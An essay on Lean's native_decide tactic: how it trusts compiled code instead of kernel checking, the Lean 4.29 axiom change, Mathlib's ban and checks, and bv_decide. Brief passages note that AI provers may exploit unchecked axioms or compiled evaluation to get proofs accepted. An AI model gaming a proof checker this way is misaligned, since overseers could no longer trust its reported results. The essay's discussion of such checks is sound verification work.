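# Lean's native_decide: whether proofs that trust compiled code should count, for people and for trained provers

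## How Lean checks a proof and what native_decide changes

Lean is a programming language and an interactive theorem prover, a system in which people write theorems and proofs in a formal language and a computer checks every step. Mathematicians use it to build Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics, and engineers use it to verify software. AI companies train models to write Lean proofs, partly because a program can grade the proofs without a human reader. In each case, confidence in a theorem depends on the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks finished proofs against the rules of its logic.

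The command native_decide instead runs a compiled program to work out whether a statement is true. If the program returns "true", Lean records the statement as a theorem without having the kernel verify the computation. Mathlib does not allow this method, but other projects use it, and people who train provers have to decide whether to reward such proofs. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how Lean ordinarily checks a proof.

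### Statements, proof terms and the kernel

The *Propositions* chapter of the Lean Language Reference defines a proposition as a meaningful statement that admits proof, which includes false statements but not nonsense. Every proposition is also a type in the programmer's sense, a specification that an expression may or may not meet. Proving the proposition means producing an expression of that type, called a proof term. The manual of Rocq, an older prover with a closely related logic, similarly describes the kernel as a type checker that verifies that a term has the type corresponding to the theorem.

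Proof terms for real theorems are long, and hardly anyone writes them by hand. People instead write tactics such as simp, which simplifies the current goal. A tactic is a program that builds part of the proof term. Lean's elaborator runs the tactics and translates everything else in the file, including notation and abbreviations, into the kernel's minimal core language. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter, Lean elaborates one command at a time and has the kernel check the result before adding it to the accepted definitions and theorems.

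This means that a tactic can be complex or even buggy, because the kernel rejects any bad term it builds. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own kernel, explains that the same holds for compiled tactics. An arbitrarily complex compiled program can search for a proof without having to be trusted, because the kernel checks the term it outputs. Compiled code is therefore normal in Lean, but with native_decide it supplies an answer without a term that would let the kernel confirm it.

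The kernel is small enough for outsiders to reimplement, and independent versions exist in Rust and in Lean itself. It can still have bugs. According to *Lean4Lean*, a paper on the version written in Lean, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel throughout Lean 3's release history. For Lean 4, however, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) release notes describe a bug, fixed on 28 July 2026, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of False, and hence of anything. The Rust checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Ramana Kumar, who found the kernel bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both.

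An axiom is a constant declared without a proof or definition, so Lean cannot check that it is true. In an example from the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* chapter, a user declares an axiom of type False and then uses it to prove 2 = 5. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three standard axioms: propext makes logically equivalent propositions equal, Classical.choice picks an element from any nonempty type, and Quot.sound makes related elements equal in a quotient.

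Running #print axioms on a theorem lists every axiom it depends on, including those inherited from other theorems used in its proof. If the list contains sorryAx, the proof or one it relies on has a gap. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* chapter advises users to confirm that only the three standard axioms appear, and treats a theorem with any custom axiom as valid only relative to that axiom. The list is a reader's main evidence of how a theorem came to be accepted, and it shows when a proof depends on native_decide.

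### Decidable statements and three ways to evaluate them

In Lean, a proposition p is decidable when Lean has a procedure that returns either a proof of p or a proof of not-p. This procedure is a value of type Decidable p, and it evaluates to isTrue or isFalse, each containing the corresponding proof. The Boolean value decide p is true in the first case and false in the second, but doesn't include the proof. A library lemma, of_decide_eq_true, establishes that if decide p equals true, then p holds.

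Take the claim that for every n below 10,000, the remainder of n·n on division by 4 is 0 or 1. In Lean it reads:

```
theorem squares : ∀ n < 10000, n * n % 4 = 0 ∨ n * n % 4 = 1 := by
  decide
```

Lean builds this procedure from smaller ones, starting with one that compares two natural numbers. It combines the procedures for the two halves of an "or" into one for the whole, and turns a procedure for each n into one for "every n below 10,000", which checks the numbers in turn. Without the bound, the search would never end, so Lean finds no such procedure and the tactic fails. The unbounded claim is still true and has a two-line proof: an even n is 2k, so n² = 4k², and an odd n is 2k + 1, so n² = 4(k² + k) + 1.

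The search can also run over propositions instead of numbers. A reply in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), the public record of the Lean community's forum, gives a procedure that checks certain statements about all propositions by testing only True and False. Classical logic supplies a nominal procedure for every statement, but that procedure uses Classical.choice to assert that an answer exists, and evaluation gets stuck there.

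The tactic decide evaluates the procedure by reduction, which means replacing names by their definitions, substituting arguments and simplifying, step by step. First, the elaborator reduces the procedure to find out whether it ends in isTrue. Then the tactic gives the kernel a short term, essentially of_decide_eq_true applied to Eq.refl true. Eq.refl true is a proof that true equals true. The kernel can accept it as a proof that decide p equals true only if decide p reduces to true, so the kernel has to carry out the whole evaluation again. For the squares, the proof term fits on one line, but the kernel goes through all 10,000 cases to check it.

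The variant decide +kernel skips the elaborator's pass. In a reply to Moreira-Rosa (2025), *About native_decide*, Lean developer Kyle Miller explained that it and plain decide amount to the same proof term, and that +kernel is nearly always faster when it succeeds. When it fails, plain decide may fail sooner, because the elaborator can unfold only certain definitions, while the kernel can unfold all of them. Neither variant adds an axiom of its own, and any independent kernel can repeat the check.

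Reduction can fail when there are many cases to check. The kernel has built-in support for number literals, so it can multiply 9,999 by 9,999 directly. But each case also requires a series of unfoldings, and at ten thousand cases plain decide is likely to hit Lean's default recursion limit. Reduction can also fail on a problem of any size if a function uses well-founded recursion, which means it recurses on a measure that someone has proved to decrease. Evaluating the function may require reducing that proof, and reduction can get stuck on the way.

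Compiled code avoids both difficulties. The tactic native_decide, also written decide +native, has Lean's compiler translate the procedure into a program and then runs it. A modern processor can easily square ten thousand numbers. The reference manual gives a similar example, using native_decide to prove that the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 sum to 500,500.

However, the program that runs differs slightly from the definition the kernel uses. Lean's core theory has no direct recursion, so the elaborator rewrites a recursive function in terms of more primitive operations before sending it to the kernel. The Lean Language Reference explains that the compiler receives the earlier version, with its recursion intact. Compilation also erases proofs and propositions, which have no role when a program runs. The two versions ought to give the same answers. A theorem proved with native_decide depends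 on that agreement, while one proved with decide does not, because the kernel evaluates its own version.

### The construction before Lean 4.29

Until Lean 4.29 came out in March 2026, native_decide worked by having the kernel itself call the evaluator. Miller set out the steps in May 2025, in the discussion started by Rothgang (2025), in *Linter for native_decide*. Applied to the squares, with p standing for the full statement, they look like this:

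```
def squaresCheck : Bool := decide p

theorem squaresAux : p :=
  of_decide_eq_true (Lean.ofReduceBool squaresCheck true rfl)
```

1. The tactic adds an auxiliary definition, a Boolean whose value is the verdict on p.
2. It adds an auxiliary lemma that claims p by way of the axiom Lean.ofReduceBool. When the kernel checks this lemma, Lean evaluates the Boolean as a program.
3. If the kernel accepts the lemma, the tactic uses it as the proof of p.

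The second step uses the axiom Lean.ofReduceBool, which takes two Booleans a and b and asserts that if Lean.reduceBool a equals b, then a equals b. Here a is squaresCheck and b is true, so the axiom needs a proof that Lean.reduceBool squaresCheck equals true. The tactic supplies rfl, which proves that two sides are equal when they compute to the same value. To check rfl, the kernel has to compute the left side.

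In the logic, Lean.reduceBool is essentially the identity function, which returns its input. But when it was applied to a constant, a special rule made the kernel call the evaluator instead of unfolding the constant's definition. The evaluator ran the code generated for squaresCheck and returned a Boolean. If that Boolean was true, the kernel compared true with true and accepted rfl. The axiom then gave squaresCheck = true, which is decide p = true, and of_decide_eq_true gave p.

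Mathematically, the axiom states only that if a equals b, then a equals b. The real assumption, that the program's answer agrees with the value the logic assigns, was in the kernel's special rule, and the axiom made the use of that rule visible. A second marker, Lean.trustCompiler, had the same purpose, and its statement is simply True. A draft in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023) gave it the type False, from which everything follows, and Mario Carneiro, who has written much of the theory of Lean's logic, remarked that "the robots have discovered that this axiom is very effective".

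native_decide always took this route, even for a statement the kernel could have evaluated instantly. When asked about this, Miller saw no reason for it to do otherwise, because a user who accepts the axiom is already satisfied with the proof. The route also prevented independent checking of these theorems. A separate checker has no access to Lean's compiler, so it cannot compute Lean.reduceBool squaresCheck to confirm rfl.

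### One axiom per computation since Lean 4.29

Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced a different construction in February 2026, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0* (2026) release notes record it among the changes of 27 March. The tactic now runs the computation itself, before the kernel is involved. The function behind it, Lean.Meta.nativeEqTrue, takes a Boolean expression with no free variables, compiles it, runs it and checks that the result is true. According to Lean's programming documentation, it then adds a new axiom asserting that the expression equals true. In outline, with a simplified name for the axiom:

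```
axiom squares.ax_1 : decide p = true

theorem squares : p := of_decide_eq_true squares.ax_1
```

If the program returns false, the tactic fails without adding an axiom. If it returns true, the kernel receives an ordinary axiom and an ordinary proof that uses it. The kernel checks that the axiom is a well-formed statement and that p follows from it. It does not call the evaluator, and it cannot distinguish an axiom produced by a computation from one that somebody typed in.

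The program therefore runs once, when the tactic runs. A fresh kernel check of the stored proof now takes the equation as given, whereas under the older construction it had to run the program again. An independent checker can now check the whole proof if its user allows the axiom, but this does not test whether the equation is true.

Breitner's announcement shows the effect on #print axioms. His example uses bv_decide, a tactic for statements about fixed-width binary numbers. It passes the problem to an external solver and then uses compiled Lean code to verify the certificate that the solver returns, so it relies on the same mechanism as native_decide. The axioms of his test theorem, bv_axiomCheck, are these:

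| Before Lean 4.29 | Lean 4.29 and later |
|---|---|
| propext | propext |
| Classical.choice | Classical.choice |
| Quot.sound | Quot.sound |
| Lean.ofReduceBool | bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5 |
| Lean.trustCompiler | |

The last two rows come from compiled evaluation, and the standard axioms come from the rest of the proof. A small native_decide theorem that Hanson (2026) posted in January, using the older system, depended only on Lean.ofReduceBool and Lean.trustCompiler.

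Before Lean 4.29, a theorem that used compiled computations depended on the same two axioms, Lean.ofReduceBool and Lean.trustCompiler, whether it used one computation or a thousand. Since 4.29, each computation adds its own axiom, whose name includes the names of the theorem and the tactic. Clicking that name in an editor leads to the tactic call that produced the axiom. The two older axioms still exist but are deprecated, and the developers intend to remove them. A rule that searches a theorem's axioms for either older name therefore detects native_decide only in versions before 4.29.

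### What has to be correct

The trusted base of a theorem is all the code and all the assumptions that must be correct for an accepted proof to deserve belief. For an ordinary Lean theorem it includes the soundness of the logic, the kernel that did the checking, and the hardware and operating system underneath. The reader must also believe that the formal statement means what it appears to mean. None of this goes away with native_decide. Drawing on an itemised list by Carneiro in *Type Checking in Lean 4* and on the reference manual, one has to add:

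- Lean's compiler, which translates definitions into an intermediate form and, for fully compiled code, into C.
- The interpreter, which executes the intermediate form. Despite the word "native", Lean interprets a user's own functions unless the project has asked for compilation in advance.
- The C compiler, clang with its LLVM back end, which turns the C code into machine code.
- The runtime, the supporting code that manages memory and implements numbers and arrays while a program runs.
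- Every annotation, in the user's file or in an imported library, that makes the compiler replace a definition's code with something else.

The annotations, which programmers use for speed, cause more of the argument than the compiler does. The implemented_by annotation makes the compiler use a different Lean function from the one used in the logic, and extern makes it call a routine written in another language, usually C. Lean doesn't require a proof that either kind of replacement behaves like the original. A third annotation, csimp, does require a theorem that the two functions are equal. Carneiro and Henrik Böving, another Lean developer, discuss all three in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) as ways that replacement code can affect a proof through Lean.ofReduceBool.

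A fault in a replacement can affect a proof only if the proof's computation runs that replacement. The computation for the squares mainly runs the runtime's arithmetic on natural numbers, which almost every Lean program uses, so a fault at the number 9,999 would be surprising. A theorem whose procedure calls functions from a little-used library relies on whatever replacements that library's programmers wrote. If a replacement disagrees with its original on an input that the computation reaches, Lean can accept a false equation, and one such equation is enough to prove anything.

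Lean 4.29 moved the assumption from the kernel's special rule to a named axiom, but the same compiler, interpreter and annotations still produce the answer, so this list is unchanged.

### A proof, a conditional proof, or a report

Once native_decide has succeeded on the squares, the result is, for practical purposes, a theorem. The kernel has accepted a term of the right type, other proofs can cite it, and nothing in the editor distinguishes it from a theorem proved by hand.

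Read literally, the construction used since Lean 4.29 yields something weaker, a proof that depends on an extra assumption. The kernel has verified that if the procedure evaluates to true, then every square below the bound leaves remainder 0 or 1. This establishes that the procedure is the right one and that no case is missing. The remaining assumption is that the procedure does evaluate to true. Mathematicians also publish conditional theorems, including many that assume the Riemann hypothesis, but that is an open conjecture of independent interest. Here the assumption is the result of a specific calculation, which the kernel could in principle carry out itself, and it contains everything about the squares that was in doubt.

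One can also describe the result as a report that a program ran on some machine, on some day, and returned true. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, came close to this view in the Zulip Chat Archive (2022). He wrote that Lean.reduceBool was never intended for formalised mathematics, and that the developers added it for users who do not mind a large trusted base, as in software verification, where many tools already rely on complex solvers. Such a report can be excellent evidence, and may well be better evidence than a long argument that two referees have read once. The question is whether it should count as a proof in a library, on a benchmark or in a training run, when the kernel has checked everything except the calculation.

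## The case for counting only kernel-checked proofs

One can reject native_decide proofs without objecting to computation in mathematics. In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk argue that a sound method can establish with full correctness even results such as the Four Colour Theorem, whose proofs use a long computer calculation. The method requires that anyone who doubts such a result can recheck all of it, including the calculation, without trusting the software that produced it. Compiled evaluation does not allow such a check.

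### A proof that a doubter can recheck

This requirement is the de Bruijn criterion, named after N. G. de Bruijn, whose Automath system pioneered proof checking by computer. Henk Barendregt coined the term in a 1997 paper, which the website pqnelson quotes. He wrote that proofs should be public and in a form that "a reasonably simple proof-checker" can verify, and that people should be able to verify the checker by hand. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) quotes a later definition, in which Barendregt and Wiedijk ask for "the possibility of independent checking by a small program". The proof may be several megabytes long, but the checker can stay small because it only has to confirm that each step follows one of a few rules. Paulson notes that someone who completely distrusts the proof can write the checker themselves, and then has to trust only that program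 and the logic.

Barendregt and Wiedijk also give a historical reason for wanting this. Anyone could follow a Greek proof, but since the nineteenth century some proofs have been so complex that only specialists can check them, and everyone else has to trust the specialists. The classification of the finite simple groups ran to about 10,000 pages and used "well-known" results, some of which turned out to be invalid. With a small checker, an outsider can test a long proof without asking an expert.

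Unlike ordinary Lean proofs, proofs by native_decide fail the criterion, because an independent kernel cannot repeat the calculation under either the old construction or the new one. For versions up to 4.28, the Lean Language Reference therefore advises against native evaluation when a proof needs external checking.

Rerunning the program on another machine would catch a hardware fault, but a mistake in the compiler or in a replacement function would produce the same wrong answer again. A second, independent evaluator would be a better test. In *Trusting native_decide* (Voss, 2025), Mario Carneiro considered what his own checker, Lean4Lean, would need to support native_decide. He would have to formalise Lean's intermediate code and enough of the compiler to prove that this code corresponds to the term the kernel sees. Lean produces the code and the term separately from an earlier form of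 the definition, which it does not store, so the compiled files lack some of the information he would need.

Not everyone thinks a proof assistant has to meet the de Bruijn criterion, but native_decide doesn't meet the standard of Robin Milner's Edinburgh LCF either. As Paulson describes it, LCF performs the steps of a proof without recording them, and the programming language's type system ensures that only the rules of the logic can produce a theorem. A sceptic has to trust LCF's kernel because it leaves no certificate to check, and Paulson is impatient with people who consider this disreputable. But every theorem in LCF still comes from the axioms by the rules of inference, while native_decide adds an axiom whenever a program returns true.

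### What a reader learns from the axiom

*ofReduceBool and all that* (Carneiro, 2025) argues that native_decide requires much more than the trust programmers routinely place in a compiler, because it means "trusting an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". These extensions are the implemented_by, extern and csimp annotations, which any library can add. Before Lean 4.29, they all entered proofs through the same axiom, so two theorems with identical axiom lists could rely on very different code. One might run only basic arithmetic, while the other might run a replacement function from an obscure library.

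Carneiro concluded that the axiom was "pretty much useless from a trust perspective" unless the reader was only checking that a proof didn't use it. The reader can ignore all these annotations unless the proof uses compiled evaluation, in which case the reader has to find out which code ran.

Henrik Böving objected that this was too broad for bv_decide, the tactic for fixed-width binary numbers. It runs code from Lean's core library, so people can review the limited set of relevant annotations. Carneiro replied that someone looking at the finished proof could not easily tell whether bv_decide or something else had introduced the axiom. If someone defends the axiom by saying that bv_decide produced it, the reader also has to trust that nobody tampered with the Lean session. I think this is the best argument for relying on the kernel, because when the kernel checks the whole proof, nobody has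 to trust the tactic or the session.

Lean 4.29 addresses part of this complaint by including the names of the theorem and the tactic in each axiom's name. In an honest project, this makes uses of bv_decide easy to find. But the name doesn't show which replacement functions ran, and it is weak evidence when someone may be cheating. When Carneiro suggested a special axiom for bv_decide in 2025, Böving pointed out that anybody else could use it too, and Carneiro agreed.

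Carneiro objects partly to Lean's record-keeping. In the discussion that Voss started, he called the current compiler "unsound by design", but suggested that Lean could ban or whitelist implemented_by and extern, and track the axioms behind csimp. If Lean did this, his case against the axiom would be weaker, but the de Bruijn objection would remain because an independent checker still couldn't repeat the calculation.

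### Mathlib's ban and how it is enforced

According to its *Linter against deprecated syntax* documentation, Mathlib does not allow native_decide because the tactic trusts the entire compiler, which is so large and complicated that it is "probably possible to prove False" with the tactic. The security firm Trail of Bits found a compiled string function that disagreed with its logical definition, and warned in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that native_decide "adds the compiler to the trusted boundary".

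Accepting native_decide could also damage Mathlib's reputation. In the discussion that Moreira-Rosa began, Weiyi Wang was happy to use the tactic in personal projects but thought Mathlib's maintainers had reason to be warier, because a suspicion that it had let an error into the library would spread even if it were false. This concern is reasonable because many other projects build on Mathlib, so doubts about the library would extend to them. Some prominent mathematicians reportedly reject native_decide proofs outside Mathlib too. Meiburg (2025) wrote in *idea* that, as far as he knew, Kevin Buzzard and Terence Tao do not accept them.

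For some time, Mathlib had no automatic check for its ban on `native_decide`. On 29 May 2025, Michael Rothgang pointed out that continuous integration, the automated checks on proposed changes, did not enforce the ban. He asked for a linter, a program that flags unwanted patterns in source code, and 39 minutes later announced that pull request 25297 implemented one.

In the discussion Rothgang started, people debated what the linter should look for. Damiano Testa asked whether it should warn about the axiom instead of the tactic. Kyle Miller at first favoured checking only the axiom, because native_decide always used Lean.ofReduceBool. Searching for the tactic's name can also easily miss uses, because users can write the same command as `decide +native` or set the option in a longer configuration expression. An axiom check catches all of these, along with any other tactic that relies on the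 same axiom. Miller then partly changed his mind, because a linter can respond immediately and explain why Mathlib doesn't allow the tactic. Eric Wieser preferred to check the axioms of the whole library once, which would avoid tracing the same dependencies repeatedly. Julian Berman suggested running Nanoda, the independent checker written in Rust, which could recheck the proofs and reject extra axioms at the same time.

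Mathlib adopted both approaches. Its linter for deprecated syntax now includes a check for native_decide, controlled by the option linter.style.nativeDecide. According to its documentation, the linter may miss the longer configuration syntax, one of the spellings Miller had warned about, and is meant as an incentive "without being a ban". Users can also turn off each of its options. The linter therefore helps honest contributors, but it can't guarantee that the library is free of compiled evaluation.

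The second check runs on the finished library. By January 2026, Mathlib had a daily Nanoda run with a list of permitted axioms, which Hanson posted in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?* (2026). The list contained the three standard axioms and Lean.trustCompiler. It did not contain Lean.ofReduceBool, so, as Hanson noted, the check would still catch a native_decide proof. But it was odd for the list to include Lean.trustCompiler, a marker for compiled evaluation.

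Chris Bailey explained that Lean's base library defines two functions, Lean.reduceBool and Lean.reduceNat, whose bodies mention Lean.trustCompiler. Every Mathlib export includes these functions, and Nanoda checks their bodies even if no theorem uses them. Without the exception, the check would flag the base library.

The exception is harmless in Nanoda, but it would not have been harmless in Lean's own kernel before version 4.29. Robin Arnez showed that users could derive the content of Lean.ofReduceBool as a theorem, with Lean.trustCompiler as its only axiom:

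1. Define one constant as true and another as false.
2. Have the kernel evaluate Lean.reduceBool on each constant. This proves that the function returns true for true and false for false.
3. There are no other Booleans, so Lean.reduceBool a equals a for every a. If Lean.reduceBool a equals b, it follows that a equals b.

The second step works only if the kernel can call the evaluator. Nanoda cannot, and it treats Lean.trustCompiler as just an axiom stating that True is true. Mathlib's list of four axioms therefore keeps compiled results out when Nanoda does the checking, but a project that copied the list into an axiom check based on Lean's own kernel would have let them through.

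Since Lean 4.29, checking a proof's axioms against a fixed list of permitted ones has been more useful than searching for forbidden ones. A search for Lean.ofReduceBool now misses native_decide, which adds a new axiom for each computation instead. None of these new axioms is on Mathlib's list of permitted axioms, so a check against that list still catches them. The exception for Lean.trustCompiler should become unnecessary once Lean removes the deprecated functions.

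The linter now discourages the tactic in source files, and Nanoda checks the built library for forbidden axioms. A daily run can find an offending theorem only after somebody has merged it, so there may be a short delay. The ban lets people recheck all of Mathlib without Lean's compiler. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* page lists several checkers that accept the complete 112.1-million-line export, the fastest in 63 seconds.

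### The kernel's own fast arithmetic

Defenders of native_decide can point out that the kernel also runs fast, unverified code. In *Way to turn off integer optimisations?* (Mr Proof, 2025), Arnez listed fifteen functions on natural numbers, including addition, multiplication, division and greatest common divisor, that the kernel does not unfold by the rules of the logic. It usually computes them with GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers. Violeta Hernández asked whether "GMP is correct" was in effect an axiom of Lean. Böving conceded that a flaw in GMP might let somebody get a proof of False past Lean's built-in kernel.

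Mistakes in this code have caused contradictions. In May 2025 Carneiro remarked that the list of built-in functions had kept growing and that "not one but two soundness bugs" had resulted. He did not identify them, but a bug that Markus Himmel found in a development version of Lean 4 shows how this can happen. Lean defines the remainder of n on division by zero as n, but the C code returned 0. *Contradiction?* (Himmel, 2021) used this mismatch to prove that 1 equals 0, since a library theorem gave 1 as the remainder of 1 on division by zero and the kernel's evaluation gave 0. The proof of False did not depend on any axioms, so #print axioms would not have exposed it. Leonardo de Moura fixed the bug the same day and confirmed that these native functions belong to the trusted code.

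According to the Lean 4.33.1 (2026) release notes, versions of GMP before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can make Lean produce unsound results in corner cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2. The developers now require 6.3.0 or newer. By default, the kernel now also rejects numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes, which keeps its arithmetic within a better-tested range.

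The kernel also runs some native code, so avoiding native code can't be the argument for the ban. With either the kernel or native_decide, a user trusts that fast routines agree with logical definitions, but native_decide requires trusting far more of them. The kernel accelerates fifteen functions on one type, the natural numbers, and a user can't add to them with an annotation. If someone defines a copy of the natural numbers under another name, the kernel computes with it in unary, which Carneiro described as extremely slow. When de Moura fixed the remainder bug, he suspected that the corresponding function on integers was also wrong, but he wasn't worried about proofs because the kernel didn't use that function. native_decide can run it, along with any other function that Lean can compile.

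Kernel-checked proofs also differ in kind from native_decide proofs because independent checkers can verify them. Nanoda uses an arithmetic library written entirely in Rust, so it can repeat the same calculation and catch an error in GMP. There is no equivalent second evaluator for native_decide. Lean4Lean offers less protection here than Nanoda because it relies on the same big-number shortcuts as the official kernel. A second checker can also share a mistake with the kernel. The same 2026 release notes describe a bug, unrelated to arithmetic, that led both the kernel and Nanoda to accept the same false proof.

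For someone who runs only Lean's own kernel, decide and native_decide differ only in how much code they require you to trust. The difference becomes one of kind when a second checker with its own arithmetic repeats the work, as Nanoda does for Mathlib.

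## The case for accepting proofs by compiled evaluation

People who accept compiled evaluation can concede that no independent checker can repeat the calculation and still think the result deserves belief. They differ in how much they would accept. The most cautious would allow compiled evaluation only inside a tactic that experts have vetted, such as bv_decide. Others would allow any native_decide proof until somebody replaces it with one the kernel can check. The boldest want Lean's developers to make compiled evaluation trustworthy, and would then allow it everywhere.

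In *Automated verification of native_decide* (GasStationManager, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Thomas Bloom asked why native_decide exists if it sometimes produces false proofs. Kevin Buzzard answered that people also use Lean for fast calculations, and that those who don't cheat get accurate results, much as Python users do without formal verification. Henrik Böving said the point was speed, because compiled code can be several orders of magnitude faster than reduction.

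### How bv_decide works

A bit-vector is a binary number with a fixed number of digits, like the 32-bit integers in many programs. Results that are too large wrap around, so people who verify software need proofs about this arithmetic in particular. Here is an example:

```
theorem add_carry (x y : BitVec 32) :
    x + y = (x ^^^ y) + ((x &&& y) <<< 1) := by
  bv_decide
```

The term x ^^^ y adds each column of digits without carrying. The term x &&& y marks the columns that produce a carry, and <<< 1 moves those carries one place to the left. There are 2⁶⁴ pairs of 32-bit numbers, so a program that tested a billion pairs per second would need almost 600 years. Compiled code is too slow to prove this by testing every case, and bv_decide uses a different method. Lean's documentation sets out the steps:

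1. The tactic assumes that the goal is false, so that some x and y make the two sides differ, and simplifies this assumption. Some goals are already solved at this point, without any axiom.
2. It rewrites the assumption as a data structure that a program can process. A theorem connects this data structure to the original goal.
3. A bit-blasting algorithm turns the data structure into a circuit of logic gates that works on single binary digits. Lean includes a proof that this algorithm is correct.
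4. The tactic turns the circuit into a SAT problem, which is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Each condition, called a clause, has the form "a or b or not c".
5. An external program, the SAT solver CaDiCaL, looks for values that satisfy every clause. If it finds some, the tactic stops and presents a counterexample. If there are none, the solver returns a certificate in a format called LRAT.
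6. Compiled Lean code checks the certificate. If the check succeeds, Lean combines the result with the theorems from the earlier steps to prove the goal.

An LRAT certificate is mostly a list of new clauses, each with pointers to the earlier clauses that justify it. Szeider (2026) gives a small example in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*. Suppose the problem contains "a or b or c" and "a or b or not c", and the certificate adds "a or b". The checker assumes a and b are both false. Then "a or b or c" forces c to be true, which violates "a or b or not c", so "a or b" must hold. The certificate continues in this way until it reaches an empty clause, which nothing can satisfy.

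Nobody has to trust the solver, because the checker has been proved sound in Lean. If the checker returns true for a formula, the formula has no solution, wherever the supposed certificate came from. A buggy or malicious solver can therefore make the tactic fail but can't make it prove a false statement. Szeider tested this with lrat-catcher, a tool built on the same checker, by introducing thirteen faults, such as changed digits, swapped pieces and truncated files, and Lean rejected all of them.

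The kernel checks the soundness theorem, but compiled code, not the kernel, establishes that the checker returned true on this particular certificate. According to Böving, the same compiled run also repeats the bit-blasting to show that the SAT problem came from the goal. Böving, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Bitvector Reasoning using Verified Bit-Blasting*, describe the result as a proof "trusting only the Lean compiler and kernel". That list should also include the replacement annotations in Lean's core library, which Böving had included when he defended the tactic that May.

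Users can also save the certificate and check it later with a companion tactic, bv_check, which doesn't need a SAT solver. This check still relies on Lean's compiler, so it doesn't satisfy the de Bruijn criterion.

### Why the kernel can't do this work

Lean 4.12.0 introduced the bv_decide tactic. According to Lean (2024), it can handle problems such as those in Amazon's LNSym project, which verifies cryptographic routines written in ARM assembly. Böving and colleagues used it to verify more than 7,000 statements taken from LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. On a standard benchmark set, bv_decide solved more problems than CoqQFBV, previously the leading verified tool of this kind.

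Böving argues that kernel reduction can't handle this workload. The bit-blaster depends on hash tables, which are fast in compiled code but slow when the kernel unfolds them. A table can contain hundreds of thousands of entries, and the certificates can be hundreds of megabytes or gigabytes in size. Recording each step of the compiled check for the kernel to verify wouldn't help, he says, because the record would be at least as hard for the kernel to process as the certificate.

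Carneiro agreed that large certificates need compiled code, but suspected that the kernel could evaluate small ones. He pointed out that people often use powerful tactics on trivial goals. Böving replied that the problems he had seen from researchers and companies produced circuits with hundreds to millions of gates, and guessed that a kernel version would help perhaps 0.1 percent of users. Neither of them had usage figures.

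Szeider's measurements support Böving on large problems. Mathlib's lrat_proof command turns a certificate into an ordinary proof term with one step for each line. On a 63 MB certificate showing that ten pigeons don't fit into nine holes, it ran out of memory on a machine with 811 GB. The compiled checker checked the same certificate in 16 seconds with 1.5 GB. It also processed a 491 GB certificate with less than 4 GB of memory, by regularly freeing the space left by deleted clauses.

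This comparison rules out only one kernel-checked method. Szeider did not time another project, lean-smt, which has the kernel evaluate a verified checker directly instead of building a proof term for each step. But closing the gap would require improving certificate size several thousandfold, and nobody in these discussions has proposed a way to do that.

For problems of this size, the realistic alternative to compiled evaluation may also be an axiom, written by hand. An earlier formalisation of the empty hexagon theorem, which states that any 30 points with no three on a line include the corners of an empty convex hexagon, used an external checker and recorded its result in Lean as an axiom. Unlike Lean's compiler, that checker, cake_lpr, has been proved correct down to its machine code. However, as Szeider points out, only unverified code connects the checker's result to the proposition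 in the axiom. With compiled evaluation in Lean, the axiom is that a specific checker returned true on a specific formula, and a kernel-checked theorem connects that result to the proposition.

### Honest tactics and general use

The Lean Language Reference uses bv_decide to distinguish two kinds of compiled evaluation. It calls uses "wrapped in honest tactics" generally trustworthy, because the extra trusted code is "still fixed and vetted". It gives no such endorsement to general use, including direct calls to native_decide, because general use can bring in replacement annotations from any library. The passage describes Lean versions up to 4.28, but the distinction depends on which code runs, and that did not change in 4.29.

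The distinction is reasonable because each use of native_decide brings in a new procedure supplied by the user, which may call functions that hardly anyone has tested. Everyone who uses bv_decide runs the same bit-blaster and checker, so reviewing them once benefits every user, and a bug has many chances to be found. For the same reason, a large number of axioms need not be alarming. One of Szeider's theorems, on the van der Waerden number w(2;3,18), depends on 914,425 compiled evaluations, but all of them rely on the same compiler and runtime.

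A verified checker doesn't remove every danger, though. Szeider also repeated the empty hexagon computation, which produced 174 TB of certificates, and Lean accepted all of them. But an early version of the tool used the same constant to stand for the incoming data in every run. Each run added an axiom about that constant, and because the data differed between runs, the axioms could not all be true. Szeider does not claim the theorem. Later versions use a separate constant for each import. The checker worked correctly, but the tool misstated the computation in Lean's logic, so reviewers have to vet how the computation is stated as well.

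Carneiro replied to the defence of bv_decide that before Lean 4.29 a reader couldn't tell a good use from a bad one by its axiom. This objection applied even when nobody was cheating. In a large project, he said, the uses people had decided to accept would be "blending into the crowd". Shreyas Srinivas compared this to a problem with Veil, a verification tool that by default marked its externally verified theorems with sorry, so users had trouble finding the gaps they had left themselves.

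Lean 4.29 largely solves this problem for honest projects, which can now allow bv_decide's axioms by name and reject everything else. The proof-checking service from Axiom Math, an AI company, has an allow_bv_decide option that accepts the axioms bv_decide generates in Lean 4.29 and later, though it is off by default. The names are still weak evidence that a proof is honest. The Lean Language Reference also treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, so its endorsement of honest tactics doesn't automatically cover them.

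### Accepting a proof until a better one arrives

GasStationManager, a pseudonymous Lean user, proposed treating a use of native_decide as verified once someone has proved the same goal in Lean without it. GasStationManager also wrote a tool that uses an AI model to look for such a proof. For the squares theorem, the short proof by even and odd cases would do. A project can keep both proofs, since the compiled one is shorter and runs faster, while the other provides security.

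Böving objected that this can't work for huge certificates. GasStationManager agreed but said the proposal was mainly for proofs by AI systems, which tend to use native_decide for small calculations. Provisional acceptance therefore suits the cases where the defence of bv_decide is weakest, because compiled code is less necessary for a calculation that the kernel could handle.

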